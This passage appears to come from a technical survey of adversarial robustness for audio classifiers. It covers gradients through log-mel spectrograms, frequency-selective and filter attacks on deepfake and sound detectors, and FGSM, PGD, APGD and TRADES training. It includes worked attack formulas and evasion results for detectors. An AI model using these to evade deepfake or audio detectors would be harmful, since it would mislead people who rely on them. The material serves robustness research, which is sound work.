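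In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) attack spectrograms of UrbanSound8K and ESC-50 directly. They describe spectrograms and waveforms as "bijectively convertible", meaning that each determines the other. This is true of an STFT that keeps its phases, but not of a magnitude spectrogram, which discards them, or a log-mel spectrogram, which also merges neighbouring frequencies into bands.

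*Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* tests whether perturbations computed on spectrograms survive conversion to sound. A convolutional network that classified music by genre from STFT magnitudes fell from 76% accuracy to 12% under a many-step attack. The researchers then rebuilt waveforms from the attacked magnitudes and the original phases, and fed them to a second network that takes waveforms as input. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 28% for FGSM and to 33% for the many-step attack. They could not run this second test for mel spectrograms because the reconstruction noise would have masked the perturbation. Even an unattacked clip had an SNR of about 9 dB when rebuilt with phases estimated by an algorithm.

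This transfer seems to conflict with the results of Subramanian and colleagues, whose waveform network was barely affected by perturbations computed against spectrogram networks. The loudness of the perturbations probably explains much of the difference. The rebuilt music had an average SNR of 15 dB for FGSM and 20 dB for the many-step attack, whereas the strongest attacks in the earlier study had SNRs above 40 dB. FGSM, the louder of the two music attacks, also transferred better, although it was weaker against the network it was computed for. Without a test of random noise at the same SNR, it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the adversarial pattern.

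Software can hide the inversion problem. *nnAudio 2* (Roy, Liang and Herremans, 2026) describes a widely used library whose inverse transform worked on evenly spaced frequencies but, on logarithmically spaced ones, returned a plausible-looking waveform that was largely wrong, without any warning. The new version stops with an error. A researcher who had used the old version to listen to spectrogram attacks could have judged the wrong sounds.

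### Passing gradients through the spectrogram

The simplest way to avoid impossible spectrograms is to perturb the waveform and compute the spectrogram from it. For a while, researchers thought this impractical. *Did you hear that?* (2018) describes the spectrogram layers of a speech recogniser as not differentiable, with no efficient way to compute gradients through them. But according to *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), Carlini and Wagner had already found a way to compute these gradients.

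The calculation is in fact short. For one window of N samples with weights w, the log-mel values are:

$$X_k=\sum_n w_n x_n e^{-2\pi i kn/N},\qquad E_m=\sum_k M_{mk}|X_k|^2,\qquad z_m=\log(E_m+c)$$

X is the Fourier transform, M is the mel filter bank, and c is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Every step has a derivative. If g_m is the derivative of the loss with respect to z_m, which the network supplies in the usual way, then the derivative for each sample is:

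$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}=\sum_m\frac{g_m}{E_m+c}\sum_k M_{mk}\,2w_n\,\mathrm{Re}\!\left(\overline{X_k}\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\right)$$

The full gradient is the sum of this expression over all the windows that contain the sample. Because of the division by E_m, a waveform attack can change the log energy of quiet bands the most. If one band has a hundredth of the amplitude of another, and c is negligible, the same change to the waveform moves the quieter band's log energy about a hundred times as much. Attacks on log-mel networks therefore tend to concentrate on quiet parts of the spectrogram, which are often the high frequencies.

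Developers no longer have to write differentiable spectrogram code themselves. *nnAudio* (2019) implements the Fourier transform as a convolution with fixed sine and cosine filters, so the spectrogram becomes an ordinary first layer of the network. Roy and colleagues describe such layers as standard in deep learning for music. Prinz and Flexer used a similar library, torchaudio, to send gradients back through the normalisation, decibel conversion, mel filters and Fourier transform to the waveform.

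For adversarial training, the developer puts this layer in front of the classifier and runs the training loop as before, except that δ is now a list of waveform samples. Every training example is then a sound that could exist, and the developer can set the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

Any processing between the attack and the spectrogram should also be inside the differentiable part. Park and colleagues found that clipping noisy waveforms to between −1 and 1 made the change that reached the network 231 to 272 times larger than the noise they had added. Their figures imply that they had scaled the recordings to an RMS of 1, in which case clipping cut off much of the sound itself. The perturbation that reaches the network can therefore differ from the stated budget, though the factor would be far smaller for recordings that already fit the range.

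### Perturbing only the high frequencies

Adversarial training can also be restricted to a smaller set of perturbations. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *I Can Hear You* for RawNet3, a deepfake speech detector that reads the waveform. When they removed low frequencies from test recordings, its accuracy on real voices held up until the cutoff reached about 4 kHz, and its accuracy on AI-generated voices until about 6 kHz. The detector was relying on high frequencies, where small changes are hard to hear and easy for an attacker to make.

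Their method, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), perturbs only those frequencies:

1. Compute the STFT of the waveform x and split it into magnitudes X_ρ and phases X_φ.
2. Choose a frequency range from f_l to f_u and find the matching rows of the spectrogram, from ⌊f_l · n/r⌋ to ⌈f_u · n/r⌉, where n is the length of the Fourier transform and r is the sampling rate. At 16,000 samples per second with n = 512, the range from 4 to 8 kHz covers rows 128 to 256.
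3. Build a diagonal matrix D with ones for those rows and zeros elsewhere.
4. Add the masked perturbation to the magnitudes, put the phases back, and invert the transform:

$$x'=\mathrm{ISTFT}\!\left((X_\rho+D\delta)\,e^{jX_\phi}\right)$$

The search for δ uses projected gradient steps. Written in terms of δ, each one is:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,D\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x',y)\right)$$

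The paper defines the limit as a distance between the waveforms x′ and x, but the ε it gives for its experiments applies to the magnitudes. These two limits allow different sets of perturbations, for the reasons above.

The detector trains on the original and the perturbed recording together, with a weight γ on the second:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L(\theta,x,y)+\gamma\,L(\theta,x',y)$$

The main run used γ = 0.1, ε = 0.005, a step size α of 0.002, two steps per attack, and the range from 4 to 8 kHz.

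Before the attack, Zhang and colleagues altered the recordings with an audio version of RandAugment, an augmentation method from image classification. It picks N transformations at random from a list that includes background noise, filters, distortion, simulated rooms and time stretching, then applies each with probability p at a random strength. They set N = 1 and p = 0.9, so about nine recordings in ten received one transformation.

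The next table gives accuracy on real and fake voices, in that order. All attacks took two steps, and the last column averages four frequency ranges.

| Training | Clean | Waveform attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% / 75.9% | 97.9% / 3.5% | 80.4% / 8.3% |
| RandAugment | 97.6% / 94.7% | 74.7% / 66.1% | 63.0% / 57.3% |
| RandAugment and waveform adversarial training | 94.7% / 82.5% | 87.1% / 12.4% | 66.5% / 15.2% |
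| RandAugment and F-SAT | 97.5% / 96.4% | 90.2% / 88.0% | 93.3% / 91.5% |

Surprisingly, adversarial training on the waveform (third row) lowered clean accuracy, and the resulting detector was worse at spotting fakes under a waveform attack than one trained with augmentation alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform perturbations may disrupt most of the features that separate real from fake voices, which overburdens the network during training.

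That may be right, but adversarial training normally helps at least against the attack used in training, as it did for Jati and colleagues' speaker recognition network. A poorly chosen budget or weight could also produce this result, and the paper lists its attack settings only for F-SAT. The result is good evidence that waveform adversarial training can fail on a detector that depends on faint cues, but much weaker evidence that it must fail on one.

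The attacks in this table are also weak. Against the ordinary detector, the waveform attack raised accuracy on real voices from 96.1% to 97.9%, though it was meant to lower it. Without a random starting point, the frequency attack's two steps of 0.0004 can change a magnitude by at most 0.0008, which is less than its budget of 0.001, and the waveform attack has the same problem. Both perturbations were also extremely quiet, with SNRs of 58 dB for the waveform attack and 69 dB for the frequency attack.

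The paper's appendix reports five-step attacks with the same budgets. The next table averages the accuracies on real and fake voices, which the test set contains in equal numbers.

| What the attack changes | RandAugment, five steps | F-SAT, two steps | F-SAT, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 kHz | 68.1% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| 4–8 kHz | 35.9% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| 2–8 kHz | 17.9% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
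| 0–8 kHz | 11.2% | 86.7% | 66.6% |
| Waveform | 38.4% | 89.1% | 73.8% |

F-SAT works very well when the attacker can change only the frequency range used for training, and the extra attack steps lower the detector's accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the attacker can also change lower frequencies, accuracy drops to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. F-SAT is still far better than augmentation alone in every row, including against waveform attacks, which it never used in training. Five steps is still a short attack, so a longer one would probably lower accuracy below 67%.

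Zhang and colleagues also varied the frequency range perturbed during training. With perturbations from 0 to 8 kHz, the whole spectrum, the detector recognised only 82% of clean fakes, compared with 96% for perturbations from 4 to 8 kHz. The narrower range leaves the lower frequencies intact in every training example, so the detector can always learn from them. The detector trained on the narrower range also did better under frequency attacks, but three of the four attacks in that average leave everything below 2 kHz unchanged, which favours that detector. For a defender worried about the whole spectrum, a fair test would compare the two detectors under the 0 to 8 kHz attack alone.

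F-SAT, which has to invert the transform at every step, is slow to train. On one type of graphics processor, training took two days without attacks, four and a half days with waveform adversarial training, and eight days with F-SAT.

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that step. Its detector uses Whisper, a speech model that takes 80-band log-mel spectrograms, and the attack changes a chosen range of bands directly, with a budget of 0.01 and five steps. The resulting training examples may not match any sound. Whisper's encoder is kept fixed, so the adversarial training changes only the layers after it.

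Whether F-SAT would help other audio classifiers depends on which frequencies distinguish their classes. Speech generators tend to leave traces between 4 and 8 kHz, and people can understand speech without those frequencies. Many birds sing in the same range, so for a bird classifier the mask would direct the perturbation at the call and leave the traffic noise unchanged. The developer would have to find a range that the network relies on too much, using a test like the one that removed low frequencies.

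### One gain per frequency band

Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, restrict the attacker much further. Their perturbation is a filter that makes each mel band louder or quieter by a constant factor throughout the clip, roughly as a different microphone or room would. They argue that in most uses of audio classifiers nobody is trying to fool the network, so the perturbations worth testing are those that could occur naturally.

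The filter is a vector h with one gain per band, and the attacked spectrogram is the original with band i multiplied by h_i. Each gain must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attack starts with all gains at 1, which changes nothing, and repeats this update until the network makes a mistake or the steps run out:

$$h_i\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon]}\!\left(h_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)$$

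Here T is the number of time frames, and x_ij is the current value of band i in frame j. The formula sums over frames because one gain affects the band in all of them. The attack therefore moves the gain in the direction that raises the loss after adding its effects across frames.

This is not quite the gradient with respect to the gain. Each entry is h_i times its original value, so the exact derivative would weight every term by that original value, and loud moments would count for more. The update weights all moments equally, so it can step the wrong way. Dettmer and colleagues also mention that at ε = 1 the attack did not reliably find the filter that sets every gain to zero, even though that filter erases the sound. Because the search is imperfect, the accuracies they measured are upper limits, and a better attack might lower them.

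The size of these perturbations depends on whether the gains multiply band energies or their logarithms. If they multiply energies, ε = 0.1 allows changes of less than half a decibel, and ε = 0.5 allows cuts of up to 3 dB and boosts of up to 1.8 dB. A real filter would add a constant to the logarithmic values in each band. Multiplying those values instead would change loud and quiet moments by different amounts, unlike the effect of a fixed microphone.

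They tested PaSST, a transformer with 128 bands, and CNN14, a convolutional network with 64, both pretrained on a large general sound collection. The tasks were ESC-50, Speech Commands and NSynth, a set of 305,979 notes from musical instruments. They trained each network five times on each task, using augmentation that randomly changed the volume, masked parts of the spectrogram and mixed recordings. Accuracy still fell sharply, even for small ε, although the attacker could choose only 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14. The attack did significantly better than trying random filters within the same limits in every case except CNN14 on NSynth.

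Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST adversarially, with ten values of ε from 0.1 to 1 on each dataset. Training with even a small ε made the networks much more accurate under attack. The benefit shrank when the evaluation attack used a larger ε than the training attack. Networks trained with a large ε lost some clean accuracy, so they advise choosing ε to suit the application. ESC-50 remained the easiest to attack, which they link to its small size, with only 1,200 recordings for training. Training took up to ten times as long on the two larger datasets.

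They test the trained networks only against filters and do not run a listening study. They say the changes are not easily noticeable at small ε, and suggest that future attacks use fewer bands, a limit on the SNR, or a list of filters that match real devices. Matching real devices would make the results much easier to interpret, because a microphone's response is usually smooth across frequencies, whereas the attack can boost one band and cut the next.

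### Realism and coverage

For the four-second siren, the attacker controls much more in some sets than in others. The STFT row assumes 25-millisecond windows and 10-millisecond steps.

| What the attack changes | Values to choose | Does the result always match a sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 64,000 | Yes |
| Log-mel spectrogram, 128 bands | 51,200 | No |
| STFT magnitudes, 4–8 kHz | about 40,000 | Yes, once inverted |
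| Filter, 128 bands | 128 | Roughly, if the gains multiply energies |

A filter has few values to choose but can still make large changes, so the table should not be read as a ranking in which filters are a small subset of waveform attacks. With ε = 0.5 on energies, cutting every band as far as possible gives an SNR of about 11 dB, well outside the 20 to 40 dB that waveform studies often use. Training against waveform perturbations at 30 dB therefore does not cover such filters, nor does training against filters cover a faint hiss. A developer who needs robustness to both has to train on both, which means computing two attacks.

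An attacker who can edit the file has no reason to stay inside a frequency band or use a constant gain. Training on a restricted set of perturbations helps against that attacker only if it also improves accuracy under unrestricted waveform attacks. F-SAT partly meets this condition, with 74% accuracy under a five-step attack compared with 38% for augmentation alone. Nobody has tested the filter-trained networks against unrestricted waveform attacks.

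Even the full waveform ball excludes some changes to the sound that cause recognition errors. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked an adversarially trained speech recogniser. Its word error rate was 9% under a standard waveform attack, but 71% when they changed an internal representation of the speech and rebuilt the sound from it.

For a monitoring station whose microphones vary and whose recordings nobody tampers with, filters are the better choice because they resemble the distortions it will encounter. However, there is less reason to search for worst-case filters there. Random filters take almost no extra computation, but Dettmer and colleagues used them only to attack the networks, not to train them. Training one PaSST on random filters and another on adversarial ones, then testing both on recordings from real devices, would show whether the tenfold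 training time brings any benefit.

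## The attack that generates the training examples

In step 2 of the training loop, the developer searches for a perturbation that raises the loss. More attack steps usually find one that raises it further, but they take more computation. Training with an attack that takes little computation can produce a network that resists only that attack.

### FGSM and PGD

The attacks in this section all use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g, which has one value for each waveform sample or spectrogram entry. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) assumes that this gradient stays the same throughout the budget, and takes a single step as far as the budget allows. The ℓ∞ version, to which the name strictly applies, and its ℓ2 counterpart are:

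$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\quad(\ell_\infty),\qquad \delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\quad(\ell_2)$$

Under ℓ∞, every sample moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Under ℓ2, samples with larger gradients move further.

In a neural network the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at x + δ before each one:

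$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)\quad(\ell_\infty)$$

$$u=\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \delta\leftarrow u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|_2}\right)\quad(\ell_2)$$

The clipping and the rescaling are the "projection", which brings the perturbation back inside the budget. For waveforms, the attack also has to keep x + δ between -1 and 1.

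PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart but had similar losses, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD finds. An isolated perturbation with much higher loss could still exist, but gradients would rarely lead an attacker to it.

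The step size α times the number of steps should be at least 2ε, because after a random start a sample may need to move from one end of its range to the other, a distance of 2ε. Heinrich and colleagues use ten steps of ε/5 for their tests, which add up to exactly 2ε.

A tiny linear classifier shows how the updates work. It takes three samples, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃, and outputs "siren" if the score is positive and "drilling" otherwise. For a siren, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The recording x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) has a score of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513. The loss gradient always points along (−2, 1, −2), so its signs are (−1, 1, −1). With ε = 0.1, α = 0.06 and a random start, ℓ∞ PGD proceeds as follows.

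| | δ before clipping | δ after clipping | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | (0.05, 0.02, −0.08) | 0.32 | 0.546 |
| Step 1 | (−0.01, 0.08, −0.14) | (−0.01, 0.08, −0.10) | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| Step 2 | (−0.07, 0.14, −0.16) | (−0.07, 0.10, −0.10) | −0.04 | 0.713 |

After two steps the classifier predicts "drilling". FGSM would have done slightly better in one step, because it goes straight to (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), where the score is −0.1, the lowest possible within the budget. PGD was slower because its random start had moved the first sample the wrong way. Recomputing the gradient doesn't help against a linear classifier, so PGD is worth the extra computation only to the extent that the network is nonlinear.

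With an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, the first step gives δ = (−0.067, 0.033, −0.067) and a score of 0.1. The second step raises the norm to 0.2, so the projection multiplies the perturbation by 0.75, giving (−0.1, 0.05, −0.1) and a score of −0.05. The middle sample has half the weight of the others and moves half as far.

### APGD

How well PGD works depends on α, and the best value differs between networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also found that PGD with a fixed step soon stops making progress, so running it for longer adds little. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size η as it goes:

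1. Set η to 2ε and take one ordinary projected step.
2. For each later step, compute the ordinary projected step z from the current point x⁽ᵏ⁾, then add some of the previous movement (momentum) and project again:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since.
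5. After halving η, go back to the best point and continue from there.
6. When the steps run out, return the best point.

Here Π is the projection for the chosen norm. The first checkpoint comes 22% of the way through the run, and each later gap is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step attack, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack explores with large steps for about a fifth of its run before it can start to refine. The only setting left to the user is the number of steps.

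Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 image networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mostly networks whose defences hide useful gradients. On average APGD was only slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the PGD version that was most often the strongest. For testing, APGD's larger benefit is that it needs no step-size tuning, which is one reason the standard test suite AutoAttack includes it.

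### What each step costs

Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. Updating the parameters takes another forward and backward pass, so training with an N-step attack takes about N + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. APGD takes the same computation per step as PGD, plus one forward pass after the last step to check whether its final point is the best.

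Training against an attack of k steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, and measured times agree closely with this rule. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports times for three methods on the small photographs of CIFAR10. "Free" adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass to update both the perturbation and the parameters, took 13 seconds per pass through the data. FGSM training took 25 seconds and seven-step PGD training took 105, so the ratios are 1 to 1.9 to 8.0. The "free" method repeats each batch several times, however, so it needs more passes through the data. If ordinary training of an audio classifier takes a day, the rule implies that training it against ten-step PGD takes about eleven days.

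*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), a study using a large collection of photographs, gives a good idea of what this computation achieves. All the networks in the next table have the same design, and the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Attack steps | Passes through the data | Gradient computations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
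| 1 | 50 | 100 | 46.4% |
| 2 | 50 | 150 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 300 | 900 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 50.2% |

The second step added 1.1 percentage points for 50% more computation. Training six times longer added another 2.0, and a third step added 0.7 for a third more computation. On these figures, the second step is worth the extra computation, and returns diminish quickly after that. However, the budget is small and training started from networks that already classified clean photographs well, both of which help an attack with few steps work well. With larger budgets, a single step can fail completely.

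### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works at first and then collapses. Within one pass through the data, accuracy under PGD can drop to zero while accuracy under FGSM rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The next table shows some of their CIFAR10 results for a budget of 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
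|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step ε | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The collapse is easy to miss because the failed networks have the best clean accuracy in the table. A developer who tested them only with FGSM would also see high accuracy. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such network during training. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

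FGSM tests the loss at only one distant point, so training can lower the loss there without lowering it anywhere in between. For example, the loss along the direction of the FGSM step might be 0.1 + 4a(1 − a), where a is the distance travelled as a fraction of ε. At the original recording (a = 0), the loss is 0.1 and rising. FGSM steps straight to a = 1, where the loss is 0.1 again, so the model appears robust on this recording. PGD with steps of ε/4 would stop after two steps at a = 0.5, where the loss is 1.1.

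Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by computing the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the loss is perfectly linear and near 0 if the two directions are unrelated. It fell sharply when the network collapsed. Before that, the average loss found by PGD was never more than 5% above the loss found by FGSM, so FGSM was an almost perfect substitute for PGD for most of the training.

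Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD. Their table doesn't quite support this, since PGD is 4.6 points ahead with the same training recipe, although it took 69 minutes and FGSM took 12. They also suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD to move every pixel by the full ε, as FGSM does. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD, so variety seems to matter little.

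They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. The start often lies in the opposite direction to the gradient step, so a step of 1.25ε followed by clipping gives an average ℓ2 norm about 0.89 times that of FGSM, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.4% and 45.6%). This is strong evidence for their explanation, since the shorter step gives about the same benefit without randomness.

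A random start only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for low cosines to the loss, but this takes extra computation. One-step training remains an active research topic, with new methods such as *SORA* (2026).

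*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares image networks trained with one-step and seven-step PGD under ℓ2 budgets. Neither set of networks collapsed. The one-step networks were more accurate under small perturbations, and the seven-step networks were more accurate under large ones.

Training with a multi-step attack does not guarantee protection against every weaker attack either. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tests five detectors of manipulated images. After FGSM training, FGSM fooled them at most 1.4% of the time, but PGD succeeded 8% to 72% of the time, as is typical. After PGD training, PGD succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, yet FGSM still succeeded 7% to 43% of the time. This could not happen if both attacks had the same budget and the detectors were robust within it. Perhaps the PGD perturbations were smaller than the FGSM ones,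 or perhaps, as the paper suggests, the detectors learned to recognise traces of the particular attack. Testing with both FGSM and PGD is a sensible precaution, even when training used PGD.

### TRADES

Attacks also differ in what they maximise. In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises the loss against the correct label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposes TRADES, in which the attack instead maximises the change in the network's output.

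They begin by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. Some recordings are already wrong without any perturbation. Others are right, but lie so close to the boundary between classes that a perturbation within the budget can push them over. TRADES has one term for each group:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in S}D\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

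Here f is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean recording. The second term, weighted by 1/λ, penalises differences between the clean and perturbed outputs. D is normally the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for clean probabilities p and perturbed probabilities q is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the classes.

Suppose a two-class network gives "siren" a probability of 0.9 for a clean siren recording and 0.6 for the perturbed one. The ordinary loss on the clean recording is 0.105, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.226. With the common weight of 6, the TRADES loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226, or about 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from the divergence. Standard adversarial training uses only the loss on the perturbed recording, which is 0.511.

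The attack uses PGD, usually with ten steps, to maximize the divergence. TRADES first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the clean recording. Without the noise, the two outputs would be identical and the divergence would be at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero, so PGD could not start.

Only the first term needs a label, so a developer could apply the second to unlabelled recordings, which are usually much easier to collect. The second term also doesn't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. If the network confidently mistakes a siren for an air conditioner, the second term trains it to keep making that mistake under attack, and only the first term pushes it towards "siren".

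On CIFAR10, raising the weight in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%, and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%. Developers can thus easily adjust the balance between robust and clean accuracy by changing the weight, which they can't do in standard adversarial training unless they mix in clean examples. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust and 84.9% clean accuracy, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for the earlier network of Mądry and colleagues.

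It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the new loss. The PGD-trained network in Wong and colleagues' table had 82.5% clean and 50.7% robust accuracy at almost the same budget. The smaller TRADES network with a weight of 4 had 82.9% and 50.3% when tested with fewer steps and no restarts. The two networks are similar in size, so a good training recipe seems to have brought standard adversarial training to about the same clean and robust accuracy as TRADES.

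### Comparisons on audio

The best comparison of attacks for adversarial training on audio is still the speaker recognition study by Jati and colleagues. They used 100 hours of read speech from 251 people and a small convolutional network with 219,000 parameters. Every attack changed the waveform, and each adversarial training batch was half clean and half perturbed. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.002 in both training and testing, and the results are averages over ten runs.

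| Training | Clean | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| FGSM | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| PGD, ten steps | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% |

FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points with almost no benefit, and the network became slightly worse even against FGSM, the attack used to train it. This looks different from the usual catastrophic overfitting, in which clean accuracy stays high and accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. The network may have learned to recognise the perturbations of its training speakers' clips in a way that did not carry over to new clips, or the training may have gone badly. Plotting accuracy under both attacks during training would help distinguish these explanations.

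Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation, like TRADES, compares clean and perturbed outputs, but it divides the difference by the size of the perturbation and penalises only the part of the result above a chosen limit. Jati and colleagues searched for each perturbation with a single gradient step. The method had the best clean accuracy, perhaps because the penalty reduced ordinary overfitting, but it failed completely against 100-step PGD. It also needed 2,500 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the other methods.

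Only training with ten-step PGD gave real protection, and ten steps seem to have been enough. The network's accuracy was 48% when the test attack also had ten steps, 45% with 20 and 43% with 100. Jati and colleagues lacked the compute to train with more than ten steps, but this slow decline suggests that they would not have gained much. Unfortunately, they did not try any number between one and ten, and an audio developer with limited compute would most like to know whether two or three steps are enough.

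Adding white noise to the training recordings requires the least computation of the alternatives, but it did not help. Accuracy stayed at 0% under PGD and fell from 25% to 17% under FGSM.

The bird classifiers of Heinrich and colleagues give reason for caution about one-step training on spectrograms. Heinrich and colleagues generated the training perturbations with FGSM to save computation, using a budget of 0.1 and adding random changes to the network's parameters during generation. Their loss is a version of TRADES for recordings with several correct labels. For the networks trained on perturbations of the class scores, FGSM raised the ordinary loss instead of the disagreement, which avoids the disagreement's zero gradient at the clean recording.

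They then tested the networks with ten-step PGD. AudioProtoPNet kept only 15% of its performance at a budget of 0.01, a tenth of its training budget. A network that had learned to resist perturbations of 0.1 would not fail at 0.01. The weak training attack is a likely cause, although a budget of 0.1 may also have been too large for these networks to resist with any training. Training one of them with PGD, even for only one of the seven test sites, would settle the question. The adversarial training did improve performance on clean recordings, so it was useful apart from security.

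Recent audio papers have mostly used PGD without comparing it with other attacks. For example, *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) trains a classifier of spoken Arabic letters this way. *TransferBreaker* (2026) instead compares networks used to generate the perturbations. It studies speech recognisers that developers adapt from a public base model, which attackers can use to compute perturbations. Training on perturbations from the base model left the adapted recognisers weaker against direct white-box attacks than standard adversarial training did. The paper's own method came within 0.6 percentage points of the standard method's word error rate in all four settings, though error rates remained high for both. The result supports recomputing perturbations for the current parameters, as in the training loop, instead of reusing ones from a fixed network.

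### APGD as a training attack

Lu and colleagues were among the first to use APGD for adversarial training on audio, training networks to recognise ship sounds. For each clip, APGD searches within the ℓ2 budget that corresponds to a chosen SNR. The abstract reports that the resulting networks resist adversarial attacks without losing clean accuracy. It gives no figures and does not compare APGD with PGD training, so it is not evidence that APGD is the better training attack.

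At the same minimum SNR, the siren's budget is ten times that of a copy at one-tenth the amplitude, so a step size that suits one won't suit the other. APGD fits this design well because its initial step is twice the budget and so scales with each clip. But a developer using PGD can get the same benefit by setting α to a fraction of each clip's ε, which takes one line of code.

The rest of APGD's features need more steps to take effect. In a two-step attack, the only checkpoint comes after the last step, so the step size never changes and the search never restarts from the best point. With three steps, a halving can affect only the final step. Two-step APGD therefore keeps only the large step size, the momentum and the choice of the best point.

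Under ℓ∞, a first step of 2ε moves every sample to the edge of its range, wherever it started. FGSM training collapsed at this step size in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The second step distinguishes this attack from FGSM. If the attack starts at zero, samples whose gradient keeps its sign stay at the edge, while those whose gradient flips move from ε to −0.25ε. The attack then keeps whichever point has the higher loss, so it can detect a bend in the loss that FGSM would miss.

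Singh and colleagues compared the two attacks by training one copy of a network on photographs with two steps of PGD and another with two steps of APGD, both using only ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, two steps | 72.8% | 45.4% | 39.1% | 16.5% |
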